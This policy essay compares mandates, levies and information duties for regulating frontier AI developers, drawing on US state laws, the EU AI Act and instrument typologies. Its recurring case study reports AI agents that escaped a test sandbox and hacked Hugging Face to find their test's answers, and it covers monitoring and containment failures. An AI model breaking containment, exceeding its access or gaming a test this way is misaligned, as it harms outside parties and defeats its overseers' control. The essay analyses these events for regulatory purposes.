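# Mandates, levies and information duties: choosing policy instruments to regulate frontier AI developers

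## What governments want from frontier AI developers, and three ways to get it

A small number of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and governments in the United States and Europe are trying to influence how they do it. Policy instruments are the means by which a government tries to change behaviour, and instrument choice is the decision to pursue an aim with one instrument, or mix of instruments, rather than another. For AI companies, the choice is mainly between mandates, levies and information duties. A mandate is a legal duty to do something, or not to do it, backed by a sanction. A levy is any compulsory payment to the state, whether it is called a tax, an excise or a fee. An information duty requires a company to publish information, report it to an authority or register with one. It is a kind of mandate, but is best treated separately because it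 does not require the company to change its underlying conduct. Finer classifications exist, but this rough one is enough for most of the argument.

By October 2026 three American states, California, New York and Illinois, had enacted laws on the most capable models. All three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Several bills in Congress would add independent audits and powers to shut systems down, but none had become law when the lawyer Jonathan Tam surveyed them in *United States*.

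### Whom the laws cover

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. A statute must use a definition that a company can check against its own records, and California's uses two numbers. The first is a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a duty applies. California's law of September 2025, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, sets this at 10^26 operations, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers Of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. An operation is a single step of arithmetic. A machine performing a billion billion of them every second would take a little over three years to reach the threshold.

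The second number is a revenue threshold of $500 million. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded this amount in the preceding year. A company that passes only the compute threshold has less to disclose. For such companies, a California State Assembly analysis of the bill mentions a high-level transparency report.

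Neither number measures danger, but lawmakers rely on such proxies because nobody can reliably predict which models will be dangerous. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. (A foundation model is one that a developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks; European law uses the term "general-purpose AI models".) The word "could" matters because dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and go undetected, so a regulator who waited for proof would often act after the model was already in use. Anderljung and colleagues treated very large training runs as a first way of finding the models worth examining, but they recognised that better data or algorithms can produce an equally capable model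 with less computation.

A revenue threshold puts the cost of compliance on firms that can afford it and spares university groups and young companies. But revenue doesn't measure what a model can do, so a small company with a dangerous model escapes the heavier duties.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, objected to such proxies in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" (veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). He then asked a group of scholars for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) judged thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommended that the state keep the means to change the figures over time or replace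 the measure. The law Newsom signed in autumn 2025 includes a compute threshold.

### Three aims that are easy to confuse

Much of the public argument about regulating AI runs together three different things that a government might want.

One aim is to prevent severe harm. SB 53 addresses catastrophic risks, which the Assembly's analysis describes as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Another aim is to share the gains and burdens of AI. Even if every model were perfectly safe, people would still worry about who gets the profits, who loses work and who pays for the power stations. The third aim is to let the public and the state know what developers are doing. This partly serves the other two aims, since officials cannot prevent harms or tax profits they don't know about. But people may also reasonably want this knowledge for its own sake, as they would want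 to know what a nearby chemical plant does.

Politicians pursue these aims together. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists bills on data centres, workers' welfare and the safety of frontier models as parts of one agenda. It also cites an exit poll from the November 2026 elections in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That figure does not separate voters worried about uncontrollable AI from those worried about their electricity bills. Bommasani and colleagues were more careful. They treated the effects of AI on labour and the effects of data centres on the environment as separate questions and left them out of their report.

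The distinction matters when choosing instruments because a policy can achieve one aim without advancing the others. A tax on AI profits might support people who have lost their jobs without making any model safer, and a strict safety rule might prevent a disaster without distributing any of those profits.

Actual bills do not reserve mandates for harm, levies for sharing and information duties for knowledge. Senator Mark Warner's bill of July 2026 on data centres would require operators to disclose their emissions and their use of energy and water, and would make tax benefits conditional on efficiency standards. The information duty and the tax provision both address the burden that data centres place on everybody else.

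### The breach of Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 helps show how the instruments differ. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models were working as agents, choosing and carrying out their own steps towards a goal, with weaker safeguards than in OpenAI's public products. They got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for public use, to look for the answers to their test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July.

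Hugging Face had by then found and stopped the intrusion on its own. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company had informed the police but did not yet know whose model was responsible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents' activity, which it connected to Hugging Face the next day. But one of OpenAI's teams had noticed forbidden internet access as early as late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings.

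The order of events is disputed. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. No court has yet tested the allegations. In a statement to CBS News, OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab" (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of the first, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

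Nobody was hurt, and the financial damage seems to have been limited. The case is still useful because an AI system did something its makers had not asked for, and an outsider bore the consequences.

### What each instrument would have done

The obvious mandate is a containment requirement. Developers would have to test dangerous models in isolation from outside systems, monitor each test as it ran and stop it if something went wrong, or face a penalty. SB 53 sets no such standard. According to the Assembly's analysis, it requires developers to state whether and how they manage catastrophic risks but does not prescribe how they should. Bonta is now asking a judge for something close to a containment requirement. His suit would force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*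 (2026). A court order would bind one company after the damage was done, whereas a statute would have bound every developer beforehand.

Whether it would have prevented the breach depends on the wording. OpenAI already believed that its test environment was highly isolated, so a simple requirement to isolate it would probably have changed little unless somebody outside the company had checked. A duty to monitor looks more promising. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face, though that is the company's own judgment, made in hindsight. Detection alone is not enough, however. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes another escape, which Bonta alleges happened on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. The company detected it within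 minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened.

Containment also takes money and time. After the July breach, OpenAI paused part of its training, moved staff to security work, and reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research". A mandate would impose similar costs and delays on every developer it covers, regardless of how careful each one is.

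A levy would have let OpenAI decide whether to test, but made testing more expensive. Suppose a state charged developers for each test of a hacking model with reduced safeguards, and set the charge at the expected damage to outsiders. If one test in a thousand led to a break-in that caused them $20 million in damage, the charge would be 0.001 × $20 million, or $20,000 a test. A developer whose better containment cut the odds to one in ten thousand would owe $2,000. Any improvement that achieved this for less than $18,000 a test would save the developer money, and officials would not have to specify which improvement to make.

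The reason for such a charge is that a developer gets the benefits of a risky test while others bear part of the risk. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders a negative externality, and Anderljung and colleagues gave preventing excessive externalities as a reason for having guardrails. Hugging Face had to rebuild parts of its systems, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists. A levy would not have compensated the company, since the money goes to the state unless the law directs it elsewhere. The figures in the example are invented. Officials had no reasonable basis for estimating the odds before July 2026, and one case is not enough to provide it.

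Bonta's suit also seeks to make OpenAI surrender the profits from practices he considers dangerous, as the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported, but he must first prove a violation. The illustrative charge, by contrast, would be due for every test of the kind, including the great majority in which nothing went wrong.

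California already had an information duty in SB 53, which gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. An official of that office told legislators in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, also thought the duty arguably did not apply, mainly because most of the reportable categories require that somebody has already suffered serious harm. What the public learned in July came from voluntary disclosures by two companies.

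If the duty had covered the breach, the event that started the 15 days would have mattered more than the length of the deadline. A deadline counted from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach, would have fallen on 4 August, two weeks after the company had gone public anyway. One counted from late May, when forbidden internet access was first seen, would have fallen in the first half of June, about four weeks before the break-in. A law requiring developers to report any such escape, harmful or not, could have alerted officials to the problem while there was still time to ask about it.

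Still, reporting an incident does not by itself prevent harm. Arnold and Llerena warn that sending information to a state agency with little authority imposes the burden of reporting without most of the benefit. They want developers to explain how they detected an incident, how long that took, whether earlier events should have alerted them and on what conditions they mean to resume testing. OpenAI did let in outside investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, but on its own terms. They examined a window of 18 days and, Mission Local reported, agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked. Under a legal duty, the developer would not decide which questions were asked.

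### An unusual industry to regulate

Very few firms develop frontier AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades the safety practices of leading AI companies, covers nine of them, KQED noted. A regulator could know nine companies individually, which no tax office can do with its millions of taxpayers. But nine companies don't produce a long statistical record of accidents for working out a safe standard or a fair charge, and somebody will always see an industry-wide rule as aimed at one company.

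The technology also changes faster than legislatures work. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and within seven months the year's most prominent incident had fallen outside its reporting duty. On 18 November California recommended new legislation, including safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers, as Varona (2026) reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*. By then, the legislators behind the three state laws had urged developers to negotiate a common framework on the pace of development, with independent verification, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They did not want the framework to replace legislation, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act and thought the developers had the technical expertise.

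That last point is probably the hardest for a regulator to overcome. Banks and drug makers also know more than their supervisors, but an AI developer's most capable model may be one that nobody outside the company has seen. The more powerful of the two models that OpenAI named in July was an internal prototype it never meant to release. Arnold and Llerena expect this knowledge gap to widen if companies use such models to speed up their own research. KQED observed that, in the week of OpenAI's disclosure, nobody in Sacramento or Washington could say how often models had escaped at companies that chose not to disclose it. Bonta has since alleged that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, compared with the 27 cases it had made public. He also alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public material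 and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

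## How policy instruments are classified and what functions they serve

Sorting policy instruments into mandates, levies and information duties is only one way to classify them. Political scientists and economists have proposed many others and have never agreed on one. In 1964 E. S. Kirschen and his associates listed 63 instruments of economic policy, while some writers use only two categories, penalties and incentives. Before proposing his own classification in *Carrots, Sticks and Sermons*, Vedung (1998) reviewed these attempts and called the search for a universal scheme futile, because the useful categories depend on one's theoretical and practical purpose.

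The choice of classification scheme matters for arguments about AI law. A duty to report incidents is a "stick" under Vedung's definitions but can be a tool for learning under another scheme. People who use the labels without the definitions can easily mistake a disagreement about words for one about policy.

### Five principles of classification

Christopher Hood's 1983 typology classifies policy instruments by the government resource they use: information (which he called nodality), legal authority, money and other exchangeable assets (treasure), or staff and infrastructure (organisation). A government can use each resource either to find out about society or to influence it. *Using Instrument Typologies in Comparative Research* (Capano and Engeli, 2022), a review of the five typologies that public policy research cites most, notes that this makes eight categories. For example, a government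 uses organisation to find something out when it sends an official to inspect a data centre, and it uses information to influence people when it issues a public warning about a model.

McDonnell and Elmore, who studied education policy in the 1980s, also looked at resources, but matched them to the problem the government wants to solve. A mandate uses legal power to constrain what people or agencies do, and an inducement pays them to do something. In capacity building, the government invests money in materials, knowledge or people. A government can also change the system by giving authority to a different body, as Congress would if it moved the supervision of frontier models from the states to a federal agency. A levy has no obvious place in this classification, since inducements pay money out rather than collect it.

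Vedung sorted instruments by how much force the government applies. Regulation (the stick) tells people what they must or must not do, economic means (the carrot) make an action cheaper or more expensive, and information (the sermon) tries to persuade them. The nicknames helped make the scheme famous, but they are misleading about taxes. Vedung pointed out that taxes on oil, perfume and tobacco are not punishments, because the consumers who pay them have broken no rule. He thought taxes and grants could reasonably share a class, because both move material assets between the state and somebody else. His scheme therefore places a tax on AI companies with the carrots.

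Even careful accounts can leave taxes out of the economic instruments. *Typology of Carrots, Sticks, and Sermons* (Olejniczak, Kupiec and Wojtowicz, 2025), for example, summarises economic means as incentives or rewards, such as subsidies and grants. It also separates the government's own attempts to inform or persuade, which are sermons, from obligations to notify, which are regulation and therefore sticks. A law that orders a developer to disclose something is thus a stick, even though it produces information.

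Schneider and Ingram (1990), in *Behavioral Assumptions of Policy Tools*, asked why the people a policy addresses might not act as the government wishes. People may think the law does not direct or authorise them to act, lack an incentive or the capacity to act, or disagree with the values behind the policy. The situation may also be so uncertain that nobody knows what to do, as in parts of frontier AI. The corresponding tools are, in order, authority, incentives, capacity building, symbolic appeals and learning.

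Schneider and Ingram's incentive category includes payments for good conduct, charges, sanctions and physical force, all of which assume that people respond to tangible gains and losses. They distinguished charges from sanctions. A charge is usually proportional to the burden an activity places on society and is meant to limit the activity without expressing disapproval. A sanction is deliberately disproportionate, because the government wants the conduct to stop. In principle, a government could use either to make an action equally unattractive, but the two differ in stigma, and often in visibility and administrative cost.

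The Canadian scholars Doern and Phidd took the legislator's point of view and placed instruments on a scale from least to most coercive. Department of Justice Canada's *There Ought to Be a Law!* lists their main categories as self-regulation, exhortation, expenditure, regulation and public ownership. In an earlier version, Doern and Wilson (1974) predicted that policies would shift over time from less coercive to more coercive instruments. This prediction can be checked against the AI laws passed since 2023.

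A single scale of coercion lets an analyst compare how far governments have gone, but the name of an instrument is a poor guide to where it belongs on that scale. A developer might find a tax of $1 million on every training run far more constraining than a safety rule with a maximum fine of $10,000. To place either measure, the analyst has to know the amounts and how likely enforcement is.

### What kind of state an instrument presupposes

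The typologies so far describe instruments by what they use or how they work on people. Lascoumes and Le Galès (2007), in their *Introduction* to a special journal issue on policy instruments, reworked Hood's scheme to include politics. For each type of instrument, they identified the relation between the state and its citizens and the kind of legitimacy, meaning the grounds on which people are supposed to accept what the state does. They did this as part of a larger argument that instruments are not neutral.

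| Type of instrument | Relation between state and citizens | Grounds for accepting it |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and regulations | The state acts as society's guardian | Elected representatives have a mandate to impose the general interest |
| Taxes, fees and subsidies | The state produces wealth and redistributes it | The community benefits, socially and economically |
| Agreements and incentives | The state mobilises others to act | The people concerned take a direct part |
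| Information and communication | Citizens follow public affairs as an audience | Decision-makers explain themselves, and those involved answer for their conduct |
| Standards and best practices | Firms and groups in civil society adjust to each other and compete | A mixture of technical expertise, democratic negotiation and market pressure |

The instruments in the first two rows are closely related, since a tax also gets its force from law. They differ in how they are judged, because people expect a tax to be efficient and a safety law to protect something.

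Lascoumes and Le Galès grouped the other three types as newer, less interventionist instruments that partly answer complaints about rigid rules. They were sceptical of the enthusiasm for agreements, arguing that governing by contract owes its legitimacy more to its modern, liberal image than to proven effectiveness, which researchers have rarely evaluated. The common safety framework that state legislators have urged AI developers to negotiate would fit this third row, and the same warning applies to it.

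The information row needs some care because Lascoumes and Le Galès used "mandatory disclosure" for the duty of public authorities to inform citizens, whereas the information duties in AI laws mostly require companies to inform officials and the public. Legally, these duties belong in the first row with other regulations. But a duty to publish a safety framework also relies on journalists, researchers and customers to read the document and object if it is poor. A single provision can therefore draw on two kinds of legitimacy.

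The article also distinguishes three functions of laws and regulations. The symbolic function is to display legitimate authority and the will to act. A law does this partly because the legislature followed the proper procedure in passing it. The axiological, or value-setting, function is to declare which values and interests the state protects. The pragmatic function is to direct behaviour and organise supervision.

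California's SB 53 illustrates all three functions. The legislature asserted the state's authority over frontier developers by passing it. It also identified the harms it regards as most serious by defining catastrophic risk in terms of large-scale death or serious injury and very large property losses. The law's practical function includes requiring developers to report incidents to a state office. When that office concluded that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the reporting threshold, only the practical function fell short.

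According to Lascoumes and Le Galès, laws combine the functions in different proportions, and in very many cases the symbolic function outweighs any organised means of action. They didn't treat such laws as necessarily empty. A political signal can help teach people what the state expects of them. The definitions don't include a way to measure the proportions, so a critic who calls an AI law "merely symbolic" still has to show that it hasn't changed conduct or supervision.

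### Five provisions, sorted three ways

Suppose that a law requires a frontier developer to publish a safety framework, undergo an independent audit, pay a flat annual fee toward the regulator's costs, report serious incidents and keep the ability to shut down its models. Fines apply to anybody who disobeys. None of the typologies was designed for AI, so the placements below apply their definitions to a new area, and some are open to argument.

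| Provision | Hood: resource used | Vedung: force applied | Schneider and Ingram: reason for compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Authority, mainly to influence | Regulation | Incentive, through fines and fear of public criticism |
| Undergo an audit | Authority, to find out | Regulation | Incentive, or learning if the audit is meant to discover what works |
| Pay a fee to the regulator | Authority and money | Economic means | Capacity building, for the regulator |
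| Report an incident | Authority, to find out | Regulation | Learning, or incentive if the report exposes the firm to blame |
| Keep a shutdown capability | Authority, to influence | Regulation | Authority, with a sanction behind it |

Under Vedung's categories, four provisions are regulation and one, the levy, is an economic instrument. This separates the levy from the other provisions but doesn't help a legislator who has already ruled out a levy and is choosing between an audit and a reporting duty.

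Hood's resources are even less help at first, because every provision in the table is a legal duty and so involves authority. His distinction between finding out and influencing is more useful. It groups the audit with the incident report, because both give the state information it would otherwise lack, and separates them from the shutdown capability. The published framework could fit either category, since officials may learn from it while public scrutiny influences the company. The fee is also hard to classify. Linder and Peters objected in 1989 that a tax uses both authority and money, and that Hood's scheme does not clearly settle which of them counts. Capano and Engeli repeat this objection.

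The incident report is the clearest example of the disagreement. Under Vedung's classification, it belongs with the shutdown capability, because the state compels both. Under Schneider and Ingram's definitions, the two probably belong to different classes. A developer keeps a shutdown capability because the law requires one and the developer would be fined without it, whereas the report may be meant to reduce uncertainty about how models fail. But if the regulator publishes the report and it alarms the company's customers, the same duty becomes an incentive. Capano and Engeli say more generally that the class of a reporting duty depends on its purpose and on what happens to the report afterwards.

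The fee is hard to classify for a different reason. A flat annual fee gives a company no reason to test its models more safely. Schneider and Ingram's charges are meant to control an activity, but this fee only pays for inspectors, so the table lists it as capacity building. A charge on each risky test, set at the expected damage to outsiders, would clearly be an incentive. Vedung's scheme puts the fee and the charge in one class, although a cost-recovery fee and a corrective tax have different aims.

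Specialists also have trouble classifying instruments. Capano and Engeli report that a tariff counts as an economic instrument in Vedung's scheme but as an authority tool in Schneider and Ingram's, because it sets a rule. Yet Schneider and Ingram class charges as incentives, and a tariff looks much like a charge.

Sorting at a finer level can reduce the confusion. Lascoumes and Le Galès separate the instrument (statutory regulation, say) from the technique, which is the type of law or decree, and from the tool, which includes the kind of obligation and whether a sanction applies. If two states require incident reports but only one can fine a company for failing to report, they have chosen the same instrument with different tools. A count of "transparency laws" would not show this difference.

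### What a typology can and cannot decide

Capano and Engeli compared the typologies of Hood, McDonnell and Elmore, Schneider and Ingram, and Vedung with Lester Salamon's. Salamon's typology rates instruments from low to high on four properties more than it sorts them into categories. Coerciveness is how far the instrument restricts behaviour, and directness is how far the authority responsible for the policy also carries it out. Automaticity is how far the instrument can use existing structures instead of new ones. Visibility is how plainly the instrument appears in budgets and reviews.

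Capano and Engeli complain that scholars use these schemes as if they were interchangeable. Similar labels cover different things. For example, capacity building includes training and information in Schneider and Ingram's scheme, but only money for investment in McDonnell and Elmore's. Categories also overlap, as the fee showed, and an instrument's function is often unclear until one knows its context. Capano and Engeli compare the result to the Tower of Babel. They ask researchers to choose a scheme that suits their question and to acknowledge what they give up by choosing it. They do not want to add a sixth scheme or impose one of the five.

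Each scheme has different weaknesses. Vedung's is the simplest, but its economic class is so broad that it reveals little about whether people respond to taxes as they do to subsidies. Capano and Engeli rate Vedung's, McDonnell and Elmore's, and Schneider and Ingram's schemes low on reliability because classifying instruments under them depends too much on individual interpretation, and they rate Hood's and Salamon's somewhat higher. To explain why a policy succeeds or fails, they prefer the scheme by Schneider and Ingram, whose categories include a claim about what motivates people. Hood's suits comparisons of what governments do, but it leaves little room for rules that companies write for each other. That is a serious gap for AI, where developers wrote safety frameworks before any state required them.

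Some of the apparent disagreement between the schemes arises because they serve different purposes. *Intellectual obsolescence and intellectual makeovers* (Hood, 2007) reviews two decades of work on policy instruments and divides it into three strains: studies that treat institutions as tools, studies of the politics of choosing a tool, and generic schemes such as Hood's own. Hood argued that these strains address different questions and so do not compete. That defence works less well among the generic schemes, which do compete with one another.

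A typology can still help officials draft laws by listing options they might have overlooked, and it lets researchers describe the laws of several states in the same terms. It can also expose a misleading name. When Franklin Roosevelt's administration created Social Security, it included a small employee contribution so that the programme would look like insurance, an example that Capano and Engeli take from Salamon. A legislature may have similar reasons for calling a levy on AI companies a "fee", and researchers can find out by checking what the money pays for and how the law sets the amount.

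A typology cannot show whether an audit prevents more harm than a tax, or how high the tax should be. Citing a typology does not supply that evidence either. Olejniczak and colleagues found that 15 of 20 major handbooks and textbooks on public policy cited the book containing Vedung's scheme, but only seven of the 20 most-cited articles that referred to it applied its concepts. In *Beyond Good and Evil in Policy Implementation*, Howlett accused both early economists and early political scientists of over-simplifying how governments select and use instruments.

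Much of an instrument's effect depends on details that the categories leave out. Capano and Engeli give the example of performance-based funding, whose effects vary with how officials define performance, who assesses it and how much of the recipient's income is at stake. An audit duty for AI developers occupies a single row of the table above, but its effects would also depend on whether the developer or the regulator chooses and pays the auditor, whether the auditor tests the model or only reads documents about it, and whether a bad report delays a release or has no consequence.

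## Mandates that require or forbid conduct

A mandate must specify whom it binds, what they must do, who checks and what happens if they fail. Illinois did this in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, better known as SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) highlights that, unlike the California and New York laws, the act requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

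### The Illinois law, part by part

SB 315 uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California. From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The duties to implement and comply make this a mandate as well as an information duty. For example, a company breaks the law if it publishes a plan to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons and then skips the test.

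The developer still decides most of what the plan contains. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists ten subjects for the plan to address, including the protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine what a model does) and the risks of using models inside the company. But the developer sets the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous.

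The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to work on site and may restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

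Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Act's audit requirement as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. The enacted text confines the audit to the section on frameworks and transparency reports, although Levi and colleagues describe it as covering the Act's obligations in general. The audit therefore doesn't cover the duty to report safety incidents, which is in another section. The auditor has to say whether the developer complied, but not whether its framework was good enough, so a company that faithfully applies undemanding thresholds should get a clean report.

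A bad report may give the attorney general, who alone can enforce the Act, a reason to sue, but it does not block a release. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

### Four ways to write the requirement

Legislators can write the central duty in several ways, and their choice determines who needs to know what.

A specific rule prescribes the conduct itself. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, give the hypothetical example of a law requiring developers to fine-tune models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it further. An inspector could easily check compliance. But legislators would have to know in advance that the technique makes models safer, and developers would have to keep using it even if they found something better.

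A performance standard prescribes a result and leaves the method open. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, presents it as a measure that would not dictate how companies build models, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. A performance standard works only if someone can test for the result. A company can demonstrate that it can shut a model down on command, but it has no comparable way to demonstrate that the model is safe.

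SB 315 instead requires developers to run their own risk management. The developer identifies the dangers, chooses the precautions and is accountable for carrying them out. This approach uses what the developer knows, but depends on it to examine its own product critically.

Prior approval forbids a release until an authority has examined the model. Under the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, the National Security Agency would review covered models for capabilities that could help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or radiological weapons. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that the agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and that release would generally depend on the developer following its recommendations. If the government missed its deadline,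 the developer could go ahead, so with too few reviewers, prior approval would only delay a release by up to two months. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 provides only for voluntary access to models before release and expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act relies mainly on risk management by the developer, but gives officials more power to judge the result. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue. The provider must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical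 infrastructure against cyberattack. In 2024, Schuett and colleagues cited such duties as evidence that governments would regulate frontier AI and that the open question was how.

The duty to mitigate makes Article 55, as written, stricter than SB 315. Illinois requires a developer to follow its own plan, while in Europe the regulator can also ask whether the plan reduces the risk enough.

Article 55 does not specify how many tests a company must run or how much risk may remain. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in some of this detail, and officials can revise it without amending the Act. Its chapter on safety and security commits signatories to examining four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must decide in advance what level of risk they will accept,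 and send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. They can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, while other companies must demonstrate it by other adequate means.

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts. It can also require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall could cost a company more than any fine if it earns most of its income from that model.

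Article 101 allows fines for intentional or negligent breaches, up to 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is therefore €600 million. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, it is €15 million, or 7.5% of turnover, because 3% would be only €6 million. The maximum is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, so it is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. When setting the amount, the Commission has to consider the gravity and duration of the breach and keep the fine proportionate. It also takes account of commitments the company made under a code of practice.

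### California's voluntary verifiers

California's laws on outside checking mostly address the supply of audits and, unlike Illinois's, don't compel developers to undergo them. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. The office of Sen. McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes it as a voluntary framework in which independent verification organisations assess AI systems under the direction of a state agency. CIO Dive reported that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

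An early version of SB 813, from March 2025, offered developers civil immunity for harms caused by an AI model if a private body designated by the attorney general had certified the model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a similar exchange, in which developers would opt in to private oversight and receive protection from civil claims when customers misused their models. Dean Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, which the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names as the bill's source.

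Immunity gives a developer a strong reason to volunteer for certification. But if a certified model is misused, the victim may lose a claim against the developer and have to depend on the certifier having done its job. Without immunity, developers have less reason to take part. A version of the bill that the California State Assembly analysed in 2026 separated minimum legal compliance from advanced standards for systems that substantially exceed it. A label for meeting the advanced standards might attract cautious customers, but it would not persuade a developer that expected to fail to take part.

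### A power to switch models off

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026. It would cover AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, if the company offering them earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), although Lieu wanted it passed before the new Congress met in January.

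The federal government has already forced models offline without such a law. On 12 June, an export-control directive from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models. Lieu argues that the directive was a blunt trade instrument that left no option between doing nothing and a shutdown with worldwide effects. His bill therefore directs the Department of Homeland Security to consider smaller steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving dependent services to an earlier version.

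The 13 July draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) limits this power by allowing an emergency order only after the department has determined that a "covered incident" has occurred. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order.

A company that defied an order could face a penalty of $20 million a day. In September 2026 Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, or about $190 million a day, so the penalty would be roughly a tenth of its daily revenue. If obeying meant taking its main product offline, a company that cared only about short-term income would do better to pay the penalty. This problem arises whenever firms treat fines as prices. But the department could also refer the case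 to the attorney general, who could ask a court for other relief.

The table shows the maximum penalties as a share of annual revenue, first for a company with 500 million dollars or euros and then for one with 70 billion.

| Breach | Maximum penalty | Share of 500 million | Share of 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, first violation | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.001% |
| Illinois SB 315, later violation | $3 million | 0.6% | 0.004% |
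| Kill Switch Act, ordinary violation | $2 million a day | 0.4% a day | 0.003% a day |
| Kill Switch Act, defying an order | $20 million a day | 4% a day | 0.03% a day |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 3% | 3% |

Only the European maximum rises with a company's revenue. The daily penalties add up over time, but slowly relative to a large company's revenue. A company with revenue of $70 billion would have to defy an American order for 105 days before its penalties reached 3% of that revenue.

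Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach of Hugging Face, but the bill might not cover such a breach. A covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and this breach began in a test. (Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Broadband Breakfast also noted that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, while the breach involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The breach involved a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which might bring the company within the bill, but the testing exclusion would still apply.

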